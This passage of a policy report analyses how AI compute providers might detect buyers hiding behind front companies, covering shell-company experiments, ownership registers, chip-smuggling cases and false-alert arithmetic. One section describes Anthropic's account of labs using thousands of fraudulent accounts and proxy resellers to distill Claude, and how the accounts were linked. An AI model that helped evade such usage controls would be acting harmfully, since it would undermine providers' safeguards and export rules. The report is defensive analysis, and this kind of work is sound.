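| Reseller | Every customer behind the reseller | One large, steady job among many small ones | The names of the reseller's largest users |
| Independent firm working under contract | Nothing, because the firm really is independent | A finished model that goes to someone else | The contract, and the name of whoever receives the model |

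Larkfield Analytics, the invented Irish customer, may combine the first two methods, with Maeve Keane as its nominee and a Cypriot company between it and Shenzhen. Both methods involve records that someone could in principle correct or open.

Resellers are a different problem, because the provider's records can be accurate and still list only the reseller. A reseller also has a legitimate reason to keep its customer list private, since the provider might try to win those customers. As a workable compromise, the reseller could name only customers above a certain size and let an auditor check the rest.

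An ownership graph is least able to detect a developer that hires independent firms. Suppose the Shenzhen developer hires several established software companies to train parts of its model. Each has its own owners, directors and staff, and better company registers would not connect them, because they are linked only by their contracts with the developer. The provider could require customers to declare when they are training a model for someone else. Some would lie, but the provider could end their service for breach of contract once it found out. It could also look for data traffic between the firms.

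### Companies sold without identification

Corporate service providers that set up companies are supposed to establish who their clients are. To test whether they do, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and emailed more than 3,700 providers in 182 countries for *Global Shell Games*.

The researchers invented 21 consultants and gave each a common male name from his supposed home country. Each consultant wanted a company in order to limit his liability, pay less tax and keep his affairs confidential. He asked what the company would cost and which identity documents he would have to send. The researchers approached each provider twice, at least three months apart.

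If a provider asked for a certified copy of photo identification, the team counted it as fully compliant with international rules. An uncertified copy counted as partial compliance, and a provider that wanted no identification was non-compliant. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, compared this first round with a repeat ten years later. (The published percentages don't add up to exactly 100.)

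| Result of the approach | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Certified identification required | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Uncertified identification required | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| No identification required | 8.7% | 10.0% |

Of the 2,781 replies in the first round, 616 (22%) came from providers willing to form a company without any identification. In the second round, the share was about a quarter. The researchers searched for providers more thoroughly the second time, and the industry had changed, so the small increase may mean nothing. But the results showed no sign of improvement after a decade in which governments adopted many new rules on ownership.

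Providers in offshore financial centers were less likely to offer anonymity than those in rich countries. In the first round, fewer than one in 25 approaches produced an anonymous offer offshore, against about one in ten in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Most American providers didn't reply, but 274 of the 660 that did wanted no identification. Allred, Findley and colleagues, in *Anonymous shell companies*, also found OECD firms significantly less compliant. A compute provider would therefore be making a mistake if it investigated only Caribbean companies and accepted American and European ones without checks.

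The researchers also varied the emails at random. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014) reports that mentioning the US tax authority or adding signs of a terrorism risk reduced both anonymous offers and compliant replies. Providers seem to have avoided these customers more than they checked them. Offering to pay a premium also made providers less compliant, which is a bad sign for any check done by a business that wants the sale.

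These results come from emails, so a provider that asked for nothing in its first replies might still have asked for a passport before completing the sale. The sample also came from web searches, because no complete list of providers exists. On the other hand, a nominee can send a certified copy of their own genuine passport. A provider that accepted it would count as fully compliant in the experiment, even though the real owner would remain hidden.

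Stricter rules may still help. Findley and colleagues found that jurisdictions with tougher laws in 2010 tended to have more compliant providers, but the laws accounted for only about 17% of the variation in compliance. The United States was the clearest exception, with much weaker compliance than expected from its laws.

### Banks and risky customers

A company needs a bank account to pay for compute, so the bank might catch what the formation agent missed. *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021) describes an experiment in which the researchers legally set up 12 companies. They randomly assigned about 12,000 banks and other financial intermediaries to receive an email from one of the companies asking for an account.

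Some of the companies looked ordinary, while others showed warning signs of corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion. The researchers took these signs from regulators' manuals and conveyed them through the country of incorporation and the wording of the email. Banks are supposed to examine riskier customers more closely, but the differences had almost no effect on their willingness to offer an account. The published version, *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024), likewise reports that banks distinguished only slightly, if at all, between high-risk and low-risk companies.

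The researchers' preferred explanation is that banks follow scripts, fixed routines that staff apply to every customer. The president of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international standards, similarly complained in 2021 that most firms made sure the forms were filled in correctly but paid little attention to the actual risks. In an earlier survey by the British regulator, more than half of banks had failed to make the extra checks required for high-risk customers, and some explained that the customers were "very nice".

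A compute provider therefore can't assume that a customer with a bank account has been through a serious ownership check. The provider's own checks could also become a formality, especially if the law requires only a completed form.

### False entries and verified identities

Many company registers record whatever the company tells them. Findley and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the British register required owners to declare themselves but not to provide proof. Its entries included a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven", and a Mr XXXXXX, and a plausible false name would be much harder to notice.

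Britain has since begun to check the identities of directors and "people with significant control", its term for beneficial owners. Companies House, which runs the register, made verification compulsory for new directors in November 2025 and phased it in for existing ones over a year. Its *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) defines such people as those who hold more than 25% of the shares or votes, can appoint or remove directors, or otherwise influence key decisions.

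By November 2026, around 90% of live companies had complied with identity verification, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026). The registrar had verified more than 12 million appointments. Verification had led to over 75,000 corrections of personal data and revealed 14,000 inaccurate addresses for people with significant control. These figures cover only the errors that the process happened to expose, so they don't show how many false entries the register contains.

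Owners were slower than directors to verify their identities. Geary (2026), in *Millions of directors still unverified*, reported that 55% of directors but only 42% of people with significant control had confirmed a verified identity by the end of June. That is a problem for anyone building an ownership graph, because a shared controlling owner is better evidence of a common buyer than a shared director. Many of the unverified owners had later deadlines, so they weren't necessarily breaking the law.

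Identity verification should eliminate made-up names such as "Mr XXXXXX". It should also make it easier to match records of the same person, because Companies House gives each verified person one code to use for every role, although it doesn't publish the codes. But verification confirms only that Maeve Keane is who she says she is, not whether she owns the company for herself or for someone else.

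### Who must file and who may look

The three largest Western jurisdictions have moved in different directions. At the end of 2026 their rules were as follows:

| | Who must file | Who may look | Are identities verified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Certain foreign companies registered to do business there, about their foreign owners | Authorities, and financial institutions with the customer's consent | Filers attach an identity document |
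| European Union | Companies, and the trustees of many trusts | Authorities, firms with anti-money-laundering duties, and people with a legitimate interest | Varies by country |
| United Kingdom | Companies, about people with significant control | Anyone | Yes, for directors and people with significant control |

The United States had planned for a national database, run by the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), to cover most small companies. In August 2026 the Treasury abandoned most of it. The department announced in *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) that American companies and citizens would be permanently exempt from reporting, and that it would delete the information Americans had already filed.

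Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* explains that only certain companies formed abroad and registered in an American state or tribal jurisdiction still have to report their owners. The exemption depends on where the company was formed, so a company formed in the United States doesn't have to file even if its owner is in Shenzhen. Compute providers couldn't search the database even before the change, but American investigators now have less information for checking a provider's suspicions. The change also fits badly with the November 2026 export rule, under which another department expects data centers abroad to identify their customers' ultimate parents.

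European registers hold more information about owners, but outsiders have found them harder to use since 2022. Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026) reports that EU law opened the registers to everyone in 2018, and that the Court of Justice struck down that access in November 2022 as a violation of privacy. At least eight countries suspended public access immediately. Fourteen formally kept it, but users often had to pay fees, identify themselves first or download records one at a time.

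In 2018, Transparency International's Czech branch used Slovakia's public register to identify the Czech prime minister as the beneficiary of a large agricultural company. For a buyer whose companies are spread across Europe, the useful record might well also be in a neighboring country. This account comes from Transparency International, which campaigns for open registers and is therefore partisan.

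Under the EU's newer rules, anyone with a "legitimate interest" may see the registers. Journalists, academics and campaigners who work on money laundering automatically qualify. So do people who are likely to do business with a company and want to keep the deal free of money laundering and related crimes. A compute provider could perhaps qualify this way, but its case would be weaker if it suspected only that a customer was secretly training a model with legally earned money.

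Many governments haven't put the new access rules fully into effect. The European Commission sent formal notices to 18 member states in September 2026. *Two months on* (Abbott Pugh, 2026) found that only Austria had brought new access rules into force by late November. Austrian authorities must now decide applications within 12 working days, and their decisions are valid across the EU. Abbott Pugh found no new steps in those two months in 11 of the 18 countries, including Cyprus, although some already had a form of legitimate-interest access.

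A provider checking Larkfield's parent before a 100-day rental can accept a 12-day wait for access. Such access is less useful for building a graph of thousands of companies, which requires bulk data. The provider may not need access at all to check individual customers, since it can require them to supply the official extracts as a condition of the rental.

Registers also leave out many smaller stakes. In September 2026 the Court of Justice held that EU law doesn't require companies to disclose all their shareholders, including minority ones (Stinga and Zachariou, 2026, *European court decides on public access to shareholder information*). To detect several friendly investors who each hold 20% of a customer, a provider would have to ask the customer for its full shareholder list.

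The European Union's *Article 10 Central beneficial ownership registers* (2024) requires national registers to include information on nominee arrangements. Member states have until July 2027 to adopt this part of the directive, which also requires registers to check that their entries are accurate. An honest nominee, such as a law firm holding shares for a client, will then leave a record that a provider could ask to see, but a nominee meant to conceal the buyer has reason not to declare the arrangement.

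### How Dutch launderers may have adapted

Owners can change their behavior when governments ask for more information. Luxembourg opened a public ownership register in 2019, and in 2020, for the first time, more companies left the country's company register than joined it, according to Transparency International EU. Some owners may have moved their affairs somewhere more secretive, and others may have closed companies they no longer needed.

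The Dutch study by Gerbrands and colleagues examines in more detail whether criminal networks changed after the EU announced its fourth anti-money-laundering directive in May 2015. That directive required member states to create ownership registers.

The researchers had records from 2005 to 2019 that a compute provider could never obtain. The records covered company ownership, employment, family ties, home addresses, shared bank accounts, convictions and contacts with the police. The team started from 50 randomly chosen suspicious transactions, found the people and companies involved, and followed their connections for two steps, with limits on how many they collected. They did this five times. They then used the Louvain algorithm to find clusters in each year's network and matched the clusters from one year to the next.

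Each cluster belonged to one of three groups, depending on whether it had any record of money laundering, of other crime only, or of no relevant crime. A statistical model estimated how each group changed after 2015. These are the averages implied by its coefficients, with nationality measured by an index that rises as a cluster becomes more mixed:

| Type of cluster | Companies, to 2015 | Companies, after 2015 | Nationality index, to 2015 | Nationality index, after 2015 |
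|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money laundering | 4.9 | 10.1 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Other crime | 4.3 | 6.8 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| No recorded crime | 4.5 | 5.1 | 0.32 | 0.35 |

Laundering clusters roughly doubled their number of companies and came to include a wider mix of nationalities. Both changes would be expected if launderers had responded to a stricter rule by adding companies and foreign representatives.

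Comparing the three groups removes any change that affected them all equally, such as a general increase in company formation, but it doesn't isolate the directive's effect. The mix of nationalities increased more in the clusters with other crime than in the laundering clusters, so a rule aimed at laundering is not the obvious explanation. The increase in companies was more specific to the laundering clusters, but these had lost many companies during the financial crisis, and by 2019 the number had only returned to about its earlier level. Some of the apparent adaptation may therefore have been recovery from the crisis.

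The study also covers only 7 to 17 laundering clusters a year and has no comparison with a country that the directive didn't cover. Gerbrands and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the announcement from that of other events in 2015 that made laundering harder. Their sample starts from transactions that banks and others had reported, so it may miss launderers who hid well. The results are consistent with launderers adapting to the directive, but they are weak evidence that the directive caused the changes.

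If launderers did adapt, they remained visible to the Dutch authorities. The average launderer gained connections to other people and companies, which the researchers argue increases the risk of getting caught. A buyer of compute who adds companies and foreign directors would also create more records. But a provider without family, employment and banking data would see far fewer of the connections, and many of the new records would be in countries whose registers it can't search.

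### Fronting a $5 million account

Setting up the companies would add almost nothing to the cost of a split-up purchase. Findley and colleagues put the price of a shell company at a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. At $5,000 each, 30 companies would cost $150,000, about 0.1% of the example's $140 million compute bill.

Large sums don't necessarily make gatekeepers more careful either. In the bank experiment, the companies claimed annual turnovers of $500,000 to $30 million, and Findley and colleagues found that the amount made no significant difference to how the banks responded. Each of the 30 compute accounts, at just under $5 million, is within that range. But the banks were answering an initial email about possible business, and some might have checked more carefully once millions of dollars began to arrive.

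A compute provider can also learn more about a customer than a bank can from an email. A customer with 1,000 H100s spends about $48,000 a day and needs engineers to keep the machines working. Keane may be able to sign a contract convincingly, but she would have trouble explaining why a training job failed overnight. The provider can ask to speak to the engineers, find out who employs them, and ask which investor or parent company supplied the money.

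Large sums also make nominees harder to manage. On paper, a nominee owner controls a company with millions of dollars in its account and could keep the money. The real buyer will usually want protection, such as a side agreement, a power of attorney or control of the bank account. All of these leave evidence, but a provider will see it only if the customer hands it over or an investigator obtains it.

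The need for 30 accounts works against the buyer as well. If each account had an independent 5% chance of being exposed as a front, the chance that at least one would be exposed is

1 − 0.95^30 ≈ 79%

The 5% is invented, and the chances wouldn't be independent, because one competent organizer might prepare all 30 companies equally well. Exposing one front doesn't reveal the other 29, but it gives the provider a payment route, a set of logins and a pattern of data traffic to look for in other accounts. These may be more useful than another name in a register.

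Some honest customers look much like fronts. A new AI company may have five employees, no revenue, a foreign investor and an enormous compute bill. Documents alone won't distinguish it from Larkfield, so the provider has to ask about its funding and its work. The *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026), from AMLA, the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, specifies what banks and other regulated firms must collect for ordinary and enhanced checks. Compute providers aren't among those firms, but they could draw their questions from these standards and apply the enhanced checks to their largest accounts.

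Providers probably would not do so voluntarily. A provider with unsold chips has a strong reason to accept a plausible answer from a customer offering $5 million, and even much smaller offers made the formation agents in the first experiment less careful. Acting as a front for a large compute account is probably harder than for a bank account if the provider investigates the customer's money and staff. If the provider collects only a passport and a company certificate, the size of the purchase offers little protection against a front.

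## Recorded cases of disguised buyers of chips, cloud computing and model access

Researchers invented the customers that formation agents and banks dealt with in those experiments. Real buyers have also used other people's companies and accounts to get AI chips and access to AI models, and investigators have publicly linked some of them. A shared owner or director was rarely the decisive clue in the four cases below. Alibaba hardly disguised its rental through a subsidiary called Apex, but that case shows how much computing power a buyer could get without hiding.

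| Case | Was a shared owner or representative visible? | What else tied the parties together | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Texas: Nvidia chips smuggled to China | None reported | $50 million in wire transfers from China | Company and owner have pleaded guilty |
| Megaspeed, Singapore: suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China | No owner in China, according to Nvidia; a former name and a powerful executive were clues | Sales, trade and inventory records | Blacklisted and under investigation; no finding of a violation |
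| Apex, Singapore: computing rented from Megaspeed | Yes, between Apex and Alibaba; none reported between Apex and Megaspeed | Prepayments and a registered pledge of assets | Blacklisted; Alibaba denies any diversion |
| About 24,000 accounts used to copy Anthropic's models | Not among the reported signals | Payment methods, timing, internet addresses and request data | Anthropic's own attribution to three Chinese companies |

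### Payments from China to a company in Texas

Between October 2024 and May 2025, the Houston company Hao Global exported or tried to export Nvidia H100 and H200 chips worth at least $160 million. The company and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports in October 2025, according to MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025). If each chip cost $30,000, that would be about 5,300 chips, less than a fifth of the 29,000 in the training example.

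A check on Hao Global's ownership would have led only to Hsu, its real owner, who lived in Texas. The connection to China was the $50 million in wire transfers that he and the company received for the scheme. A chip seller wouldn't normally see those transfers, only the account that pays its own invoice, so it would have to ask where the money came from or rely on the bank to ask. The transfers are strong evidence in a prosecution, but they may not be what first alerted investigators.

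Seventeen people had faced charges in six American chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration by November 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). Most public details of such cases are still allegations. Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026) reported, for example, that prosecutors charged three men tied to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, in March 2026. If the charges are true, people close to a supplier took part in the smuggling, and checking who owned the supplier's customers would have done little to stop them.

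Singapore's investigation of fraud in server sales began with an anonymous tip-off, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025). An informant can point to a connection that doesn't appear in any register.

### Megaspeed's owner on paper

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud-computing company that became an official Nvidia partner in November 2023. American authorities suspect it helped Chinese customers get chips they weren't allowed to buy. The Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity while monitoring chip sales for diversion, and opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June its agents inspected the company together with Singaporean officials. The US Department of Justice then took over the criminal investigation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and as of late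 November 2026 no authority had found that it broke the rules, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026).

According to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company alleged to have helped China*, Nvidia said that a company outside China owned all of Megaspeed and ran it, and that nobody in China held shares in it. Former American officials argued that Megaspeed's links to China and to sanctioned firms should have ruled out the sales anyway. Both sides could be right, since a company formally owned outside China can still buy for someone in China.

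Corporate filings show that Megaspeed was called 7Road International until March 2023, which was a reason to look further. Senator Cotton's office (2025) described Megaspeed as a spin-off of 7Road, "a Chinese government-owned cloud company". A provider can easily look up a company's former name and compare it with the names of known Chinese companies, though a match doesn't prove current control.

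The other clue was Alice Huang's continued role at Megaspeed. Huang, a Hong Kong resident, controlled the company until late 2023, when she transferred her ownership to Swiftdata, another Singapore company. She was still chief executive and chairperson in 2025, and *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang* (Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026) calls her "one of the key controllers". A graph would have had to cover representatives as well as current shareholders to include her after the transfer.

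A cloud salesperson who asked Huang about her role might not have received an accurate answer. Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that she had committed an offence over the company's suspected false declarations, but they judged that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role. They issued her a stern warning and barred her from returning to the country.

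The police also had trouble tracing the servers. Companies under investigation had bought servers and shipped them through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone elsewhere. They needed records from the countries where the servers started and ended up. The Ministry of Home Affairs complained that Super Micro had given only limited cooperation and that repeated requests to the United States had brought little help. A compute provider has far less power to obtain foreign records than a police force.

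Nvidia told American officials that Megaspeed had bought 50,000 fewer chips through Nvidia's hardware partners than it actually had, according to Bloomberg reporting described in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware. The undercount matters for detecting split-up purchases because it happened even though the buyer's name was known, and it was larger than the number of chips needed in the training example.

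Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* mentions a further possible link, a Chinese company that had used the same branding and advertised jobs near Shanghai for work on restricted Nvidia chips. The source is a news aggregator, so this is only a lead, but recruitment is a sensible place to look because a front company may have to advertise for someone to run the machines.

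In November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, Swiftdata, four Megaspeed subsidiaries and Apex to its Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the notice cites a significant risk of diversion but doesn't state that any diversion occurred. A company can therefore be on the list even if no official has proved whom it was buying for.

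### Renting in the open

Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by Alibaba, rented computing from Megaspeed. Apex's address is Lazada One, an office building leased by Alibaba and its shopping subsidiary Lazada. Anyone who checked Apex's ownership would have immediately found a Chinese parent.

Alibaba had little reason to hide, because American rules largely blocked the sale of the best chips to China but didn't fully cover renting them abroad. The chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP acknowledged this gap in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), where he praised the November 2026 rule for closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years". The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule also required licenses for sending advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies.

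Reuters reviewed 110 of Megaspeed's internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion in total. In two of them, from March 2025, Apex's deposits came to $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and $1.52 billion for another 440, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). That is about $3.45 million per system, roughly the cost of a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. If the systems were such racks, the two entries cover about 76,000 chips, nearly six times the 13,000 B200s that could complete the example's training run in 100 days.

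AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) reports that the documents don't identify the end users or show whether Chinese firms used the chips remotely or whether any hardware reached China. Reuters also couldn't establish which deals were completed. But the documents do show one openly Chinese-owned company arranging, under its own name, far more computing than a frontier run needs.

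Rules from 2023 did restrict the shipment of advanced chips acquired on behalf of Chinese companies. A large deposit can make it hard to tell whether a customer is renting a data center's existing chips or paying the data center to buy chips on its behalf. Culper Research, an investment firm that stood to profit if Nvidia's shares fell, alleged that Alibaba may have used Apex to channel billions of dollars into Megaspeed's chip purchases. A person familiar with the arrangement told Reuters that prepayments like these are common between data centers and their customers. The size of the deposits is consistent with Culper's account, but a customer might also pay that much to secure scarce chips.

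An ownership graph of the seven blacklisted companies would have put Swiftdata, Megaspeed and the subsidiaries in one cluster and Apex and Alibaba in another, with no reported owner or director linking the two. Journalists connected the clusters through a June 2024 security agreement, in which Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix pledged equipment and other assets to Apex. The agreement was in Malaysian corporate records and still active in November 2026, according to *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026).

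A provider could add registered pledges to its graph as another kind of link. It would have to discount banks and other ordinary lenders, as it does with busy directors. A pledge to a company that isn't a lender is more unusual and probably deserves a closer look.

### Quantities that match

The contract records contain another possible link. Apex had a $1.1 billion supplementary agreement for 44,820 petaflops of extra capacity (one petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). In July 2025, Speedmatrix recorded an order for 249 modules of Nvidia's GB300 chips from Aivres, a California server maker with ownership ties to the blacklisted Chinese company Inspur. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips in November 2025.

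If a module is the standard rack of 72 chips, each with a dense 16-bit peak of 2.5 petaflops, the three quantities can be compared:

| Record | Quantity given | In GB300 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Apex's supplementary agreement | 44,820 petaflops | 17,928 |
| Speedmatrix's order from Aivres | 249 modules | 17,928 |
| Malaysian imports in November 2025 | At least 17,544 chips | At least 17,544 |

The contract and the order match exactly, and the recorded imports come to about 98% of them. The imports were worth $787 million, which is also about 98% of the order's $804 million value. Another of Apex's agreements was for 2,248 computing modules, and Speedmatrix ordered the same number of servers with H200 chips.

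These matches suggest that Megaspeed bought particular machines to serve Apex. They are inferred from published figures, and neither Reuters nor any authority has reported them as findings. They don't show who used the chips or that anyone broke the law. But an investigator who has both the customer's contract and the supplier's order can use such matches to connect two companies with no common owner.

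The order's date is also interesting, because Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, a month earlier. An order placed with a server maker can get around a chip maker's ban if the chip maker doesn't find out where the servers are going. (Nvidia later said it was completing its checks on Aivres and didn't plan to sell to it.)

The $13.3 billion total for Megaspeed's contracts is misleading because it includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping deals. About $300 million of it is for cloud agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries. The same chips can therefore be counted in the purchase, again in an internal lease and again in the customer's contract. To find a buyer's total compute, an investigator has to trace each contract to physical machines or measured use.

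### What linked the accounts copying Claude

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has published the closest thing to a case of one buyer behind many accounts. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation is a normal technique, but Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude this way, and it doesn't offer Claude commercially in China.

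Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the company recognized that certain accounts were working together and then identified who was behind them. It linked DeepSeek's accounts to one another through their identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It then traced them to specific researchers using request metadata, the technical details sent with each prompt. Moonshot spread its work across hundreds of accounts of different types, which made the coordination harder to detect, but the request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

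MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges. Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model. Thousands of requests switching together suggest a single decision-maker, although many customers try a new model quickly.

A compute provider could use a similar test. In most large training runs, the machines wait for each other's updates, so if a run is split across accounts, a breakdown in one stalls the others. If Cedar's machines fall idle several times in a row just as Alder's go down for maintenance, it is probably not a coincidence. Training methods that let distant machines work independently for long periods would weaken this test.

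The signals Anthropic lists don't include owners or directors. Many of the accounts may have had no company behind them, and so no shareholders to look up.

Anthropic says it is highly confident in its attributions, partly because other companies had seen the same activity on their own platforms. None of the three accused companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. The attributions are one company's conclusions about its competitors, based on data that outsiders mostly can't examine, so they carry less weight than Hsu's guilty plea. However, Anthropic's account of how it found the links is more detailed than anything public about Hao Global.

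The companies reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access to AI models. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Linking all 20,000 accounts would have correctly identified the reseller but wrongly grouped the unrelated customers with the companies. A provider that groups compute customers by a shared payment account can make the same mistake.

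### Cheap accounts and large contracts

Anthropic's success doesn't carry over directly to compute, because small model-access accounts are easier to replace than compute accounts. The 24,000 accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each. Each ban removed about 0.004% of the buyers' accounts, and Anthropic found that a new account replaced each one it banned. A developer with 30 compute accounts loses more than 3% of its chips when a provider closes one, and must negotiate another contract worth nearly $5 million to replace it.

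A provider can detect repetition much more easily when thousands of accounts send variations of the same prompt than it can detect similarities among 30 accounts. Anthropic could also study the prompts, whereas a compute provider can examine only traffic, power use and billing.

On the other hand, a provider can interview 30 customers who each want 1,000 chips, which no company could do with 24,000 customers who each made a few hundred requests. The accounts used for distillation also didn't have to exchange data with each other, as accounts in a split training run do, because the answers each one collected could go into one file afterwards.

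A compute provider should therefore expect fewer automatic clues than Anthropic had, and rely more on documents and conversations. Shared payment methods are useful clues in both settings, but someone running thousands of throwaway accounts has more reason to reuse a card than a buyer spending $140 million, who can afford 30 bank accounts.

### The buyers nobody caught

Public cases come from schemes that failed, or from arrangements like Apex's that were barely hidden, so they make careless mistakes look more common than they are. Suppose 40 buyers are hiding behind other companies. Ten reuse a payment account, and investigators catch eight of those. The other 30 keep their payments separate, and investigators catch two. A shared payment account would then appear in 80% of the recorded cases, although only 25% of the hidden buyers had one.

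The same problem makes it hard to judge from these cases how useful ownership links are for detection. Shared owners may rarely appear in them because sensible buyers avoid sharing owners, or because nobody searched for them systematically. American officials found Megaspeed by monitoring chip sales, so the evidence that followed was about chips. Successful checks can also go unrecorded, since a provider that turns a customer away over a suspicious director has no reason to announce it.

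There appears to be no public case in which one actor used many nominal customers to assemble enough computing for a frontier training run, though a court file or news story could contain one without describing it in those terms. The known cases come close in different ways. Anthropic found thousands of accounts acting for a few companies, but they were buying a model's answers rather than the computing power to train one. Apex contracted for computing on a frontier scale and paid several providers in advance, but it did so as a declared subsidiary of Alibaba.

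This absence is weak evidence about how buyers will behave from now on. Until an American rule took effect in November 2026, a Chinese company could rent tens of thousands of chips openly, so it had no need to split its order among 30 invented customers.

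## How many innocent customers would be flagged

If few buyers have yet had a reason to split their orders, nearly every link a provider finds between its customers will have an innocent explanation. Even with an accurate test, a provider that overlooks this could spend most of its time questioning honest companies.

### Why honest customers share people

| Customers | What links them in the graph | What would usually settle it |
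|---|---|---|
| Subsidiaries of a corporate group | The same parent, often the same board | The group's accounts |
| Start-ups backed by one venture investor | A partner of the fund on each board | The fund's list of investments |
| Clients of a professional director | The director | The director's other boards |
| Clients of a formation agent | An address, sometimes a director too | The number of companies at the address |
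| Companies owned by a state fund | A majority owner | The fund's annual report |
| University spin-offs | The university's shares, or a professor on several boards | The university's list of spin-offs |
| Customers of a reseller | A payment account or technical contact | The reseller's contracts |
| Strangers with the same name | Nothing real | Full dates of birth |

In the first seven rows, the link is real but the suspicion is mistaken. Better company data won't remove these cases and may add to them, because fuller shareholder records will reveal more companies owned by the same state fund. Better data helps only with the last row, where strangers are mistakenly linked.

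The number of boards a director sits on doesn't separate honest customers from dishonest ones. Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues noted that the Dutch directors with many posts included people in fund management, real estate and food processing, as well as corporate service providers.

Start-ups that share a venture investor may be the hardest innocent customers to clear. Even one young AI company can resemble a front. If a partner at a venture fund sits on the boards of 12 such start-ups, and each rents several hundred chips, their rentals would look very much like one buyer's split-up purchase.

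### Sixty hidden accounts among 5,000 customers

How many customers a provider would wrongly flag depends on numbers that nobody has measured, so the ones here are invented. A provider has 5,000 business customers, and two buyers are each hiding behind 30 of the accounts. An ownership test catches 70% of the hidden accounts and wrongly flags 5% of the innocent ones:

true alerts = 60 × 0.70 = 42

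false alerts = 4,940 × 0.05 = 247

share of alerts that are right = 42 ÷ (42 + 247) ≈ 15%

The test clears 95% of innocent customers, but 85% of its alerts are wrong because innocent accounts outnumber hidden ones by 82 to one. Banks call the 85% their "false positive rate", while statisticians use the phrase for the 5% of innocent customers who are flagged, so a source that uses it could mean either.

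The provider can then apply a second test to the flagged accounts, based on how they use their chips, such as the workload test described earlier. If this test keeps 90% of the true alerts and 10% of the false ones, about 38 true and 25 false alerts remain, so 60% are correct. However, the provider now misses 22 hidden accounts instead of 18.

The same result follows from multiplying odds:

(60 ÷ 4,940) × (0.70 ÷ 0.05) × (0.90 ÷ 0.10) ≈ 1.5 true alerts for each false one

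This multiplication assumes that the tests make independent mistakes. They may well not. Subsidiaries of one group share an owner and also send each other data, and the 12 start-ups share a director and all train models. The innocent customers that fail the first test are therefore more likely than others to fail the second. Here is what happens if the second test still keeps 90% of the true alerts but removes fewer of the false ones:

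| False alerts the second test keeps | Number left | Share of all alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25 | 60% |
| 30% | 74 | 34% |
| 50% | 124 | 23% |
| 90% | 222 | 15% |

In the last row, the second test's only effect is to make the provider miss four hidden accounts. A provider should therefore measure the second test's errors on customers that share an owner or director, because the error rate for customers in general will understate the rate for this group.

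Sixty hidden accounts may also be too high an estimate. With one hidden buyer instead of two, the first test gives 21 true alerts and about 249 false ones, so 8% of its alerts are correct. With no hidden buyers, it gives 250 false alerts. Because hidden accounts come in groups of about 30, many providers probably have none, and every alert they investigate will be false.

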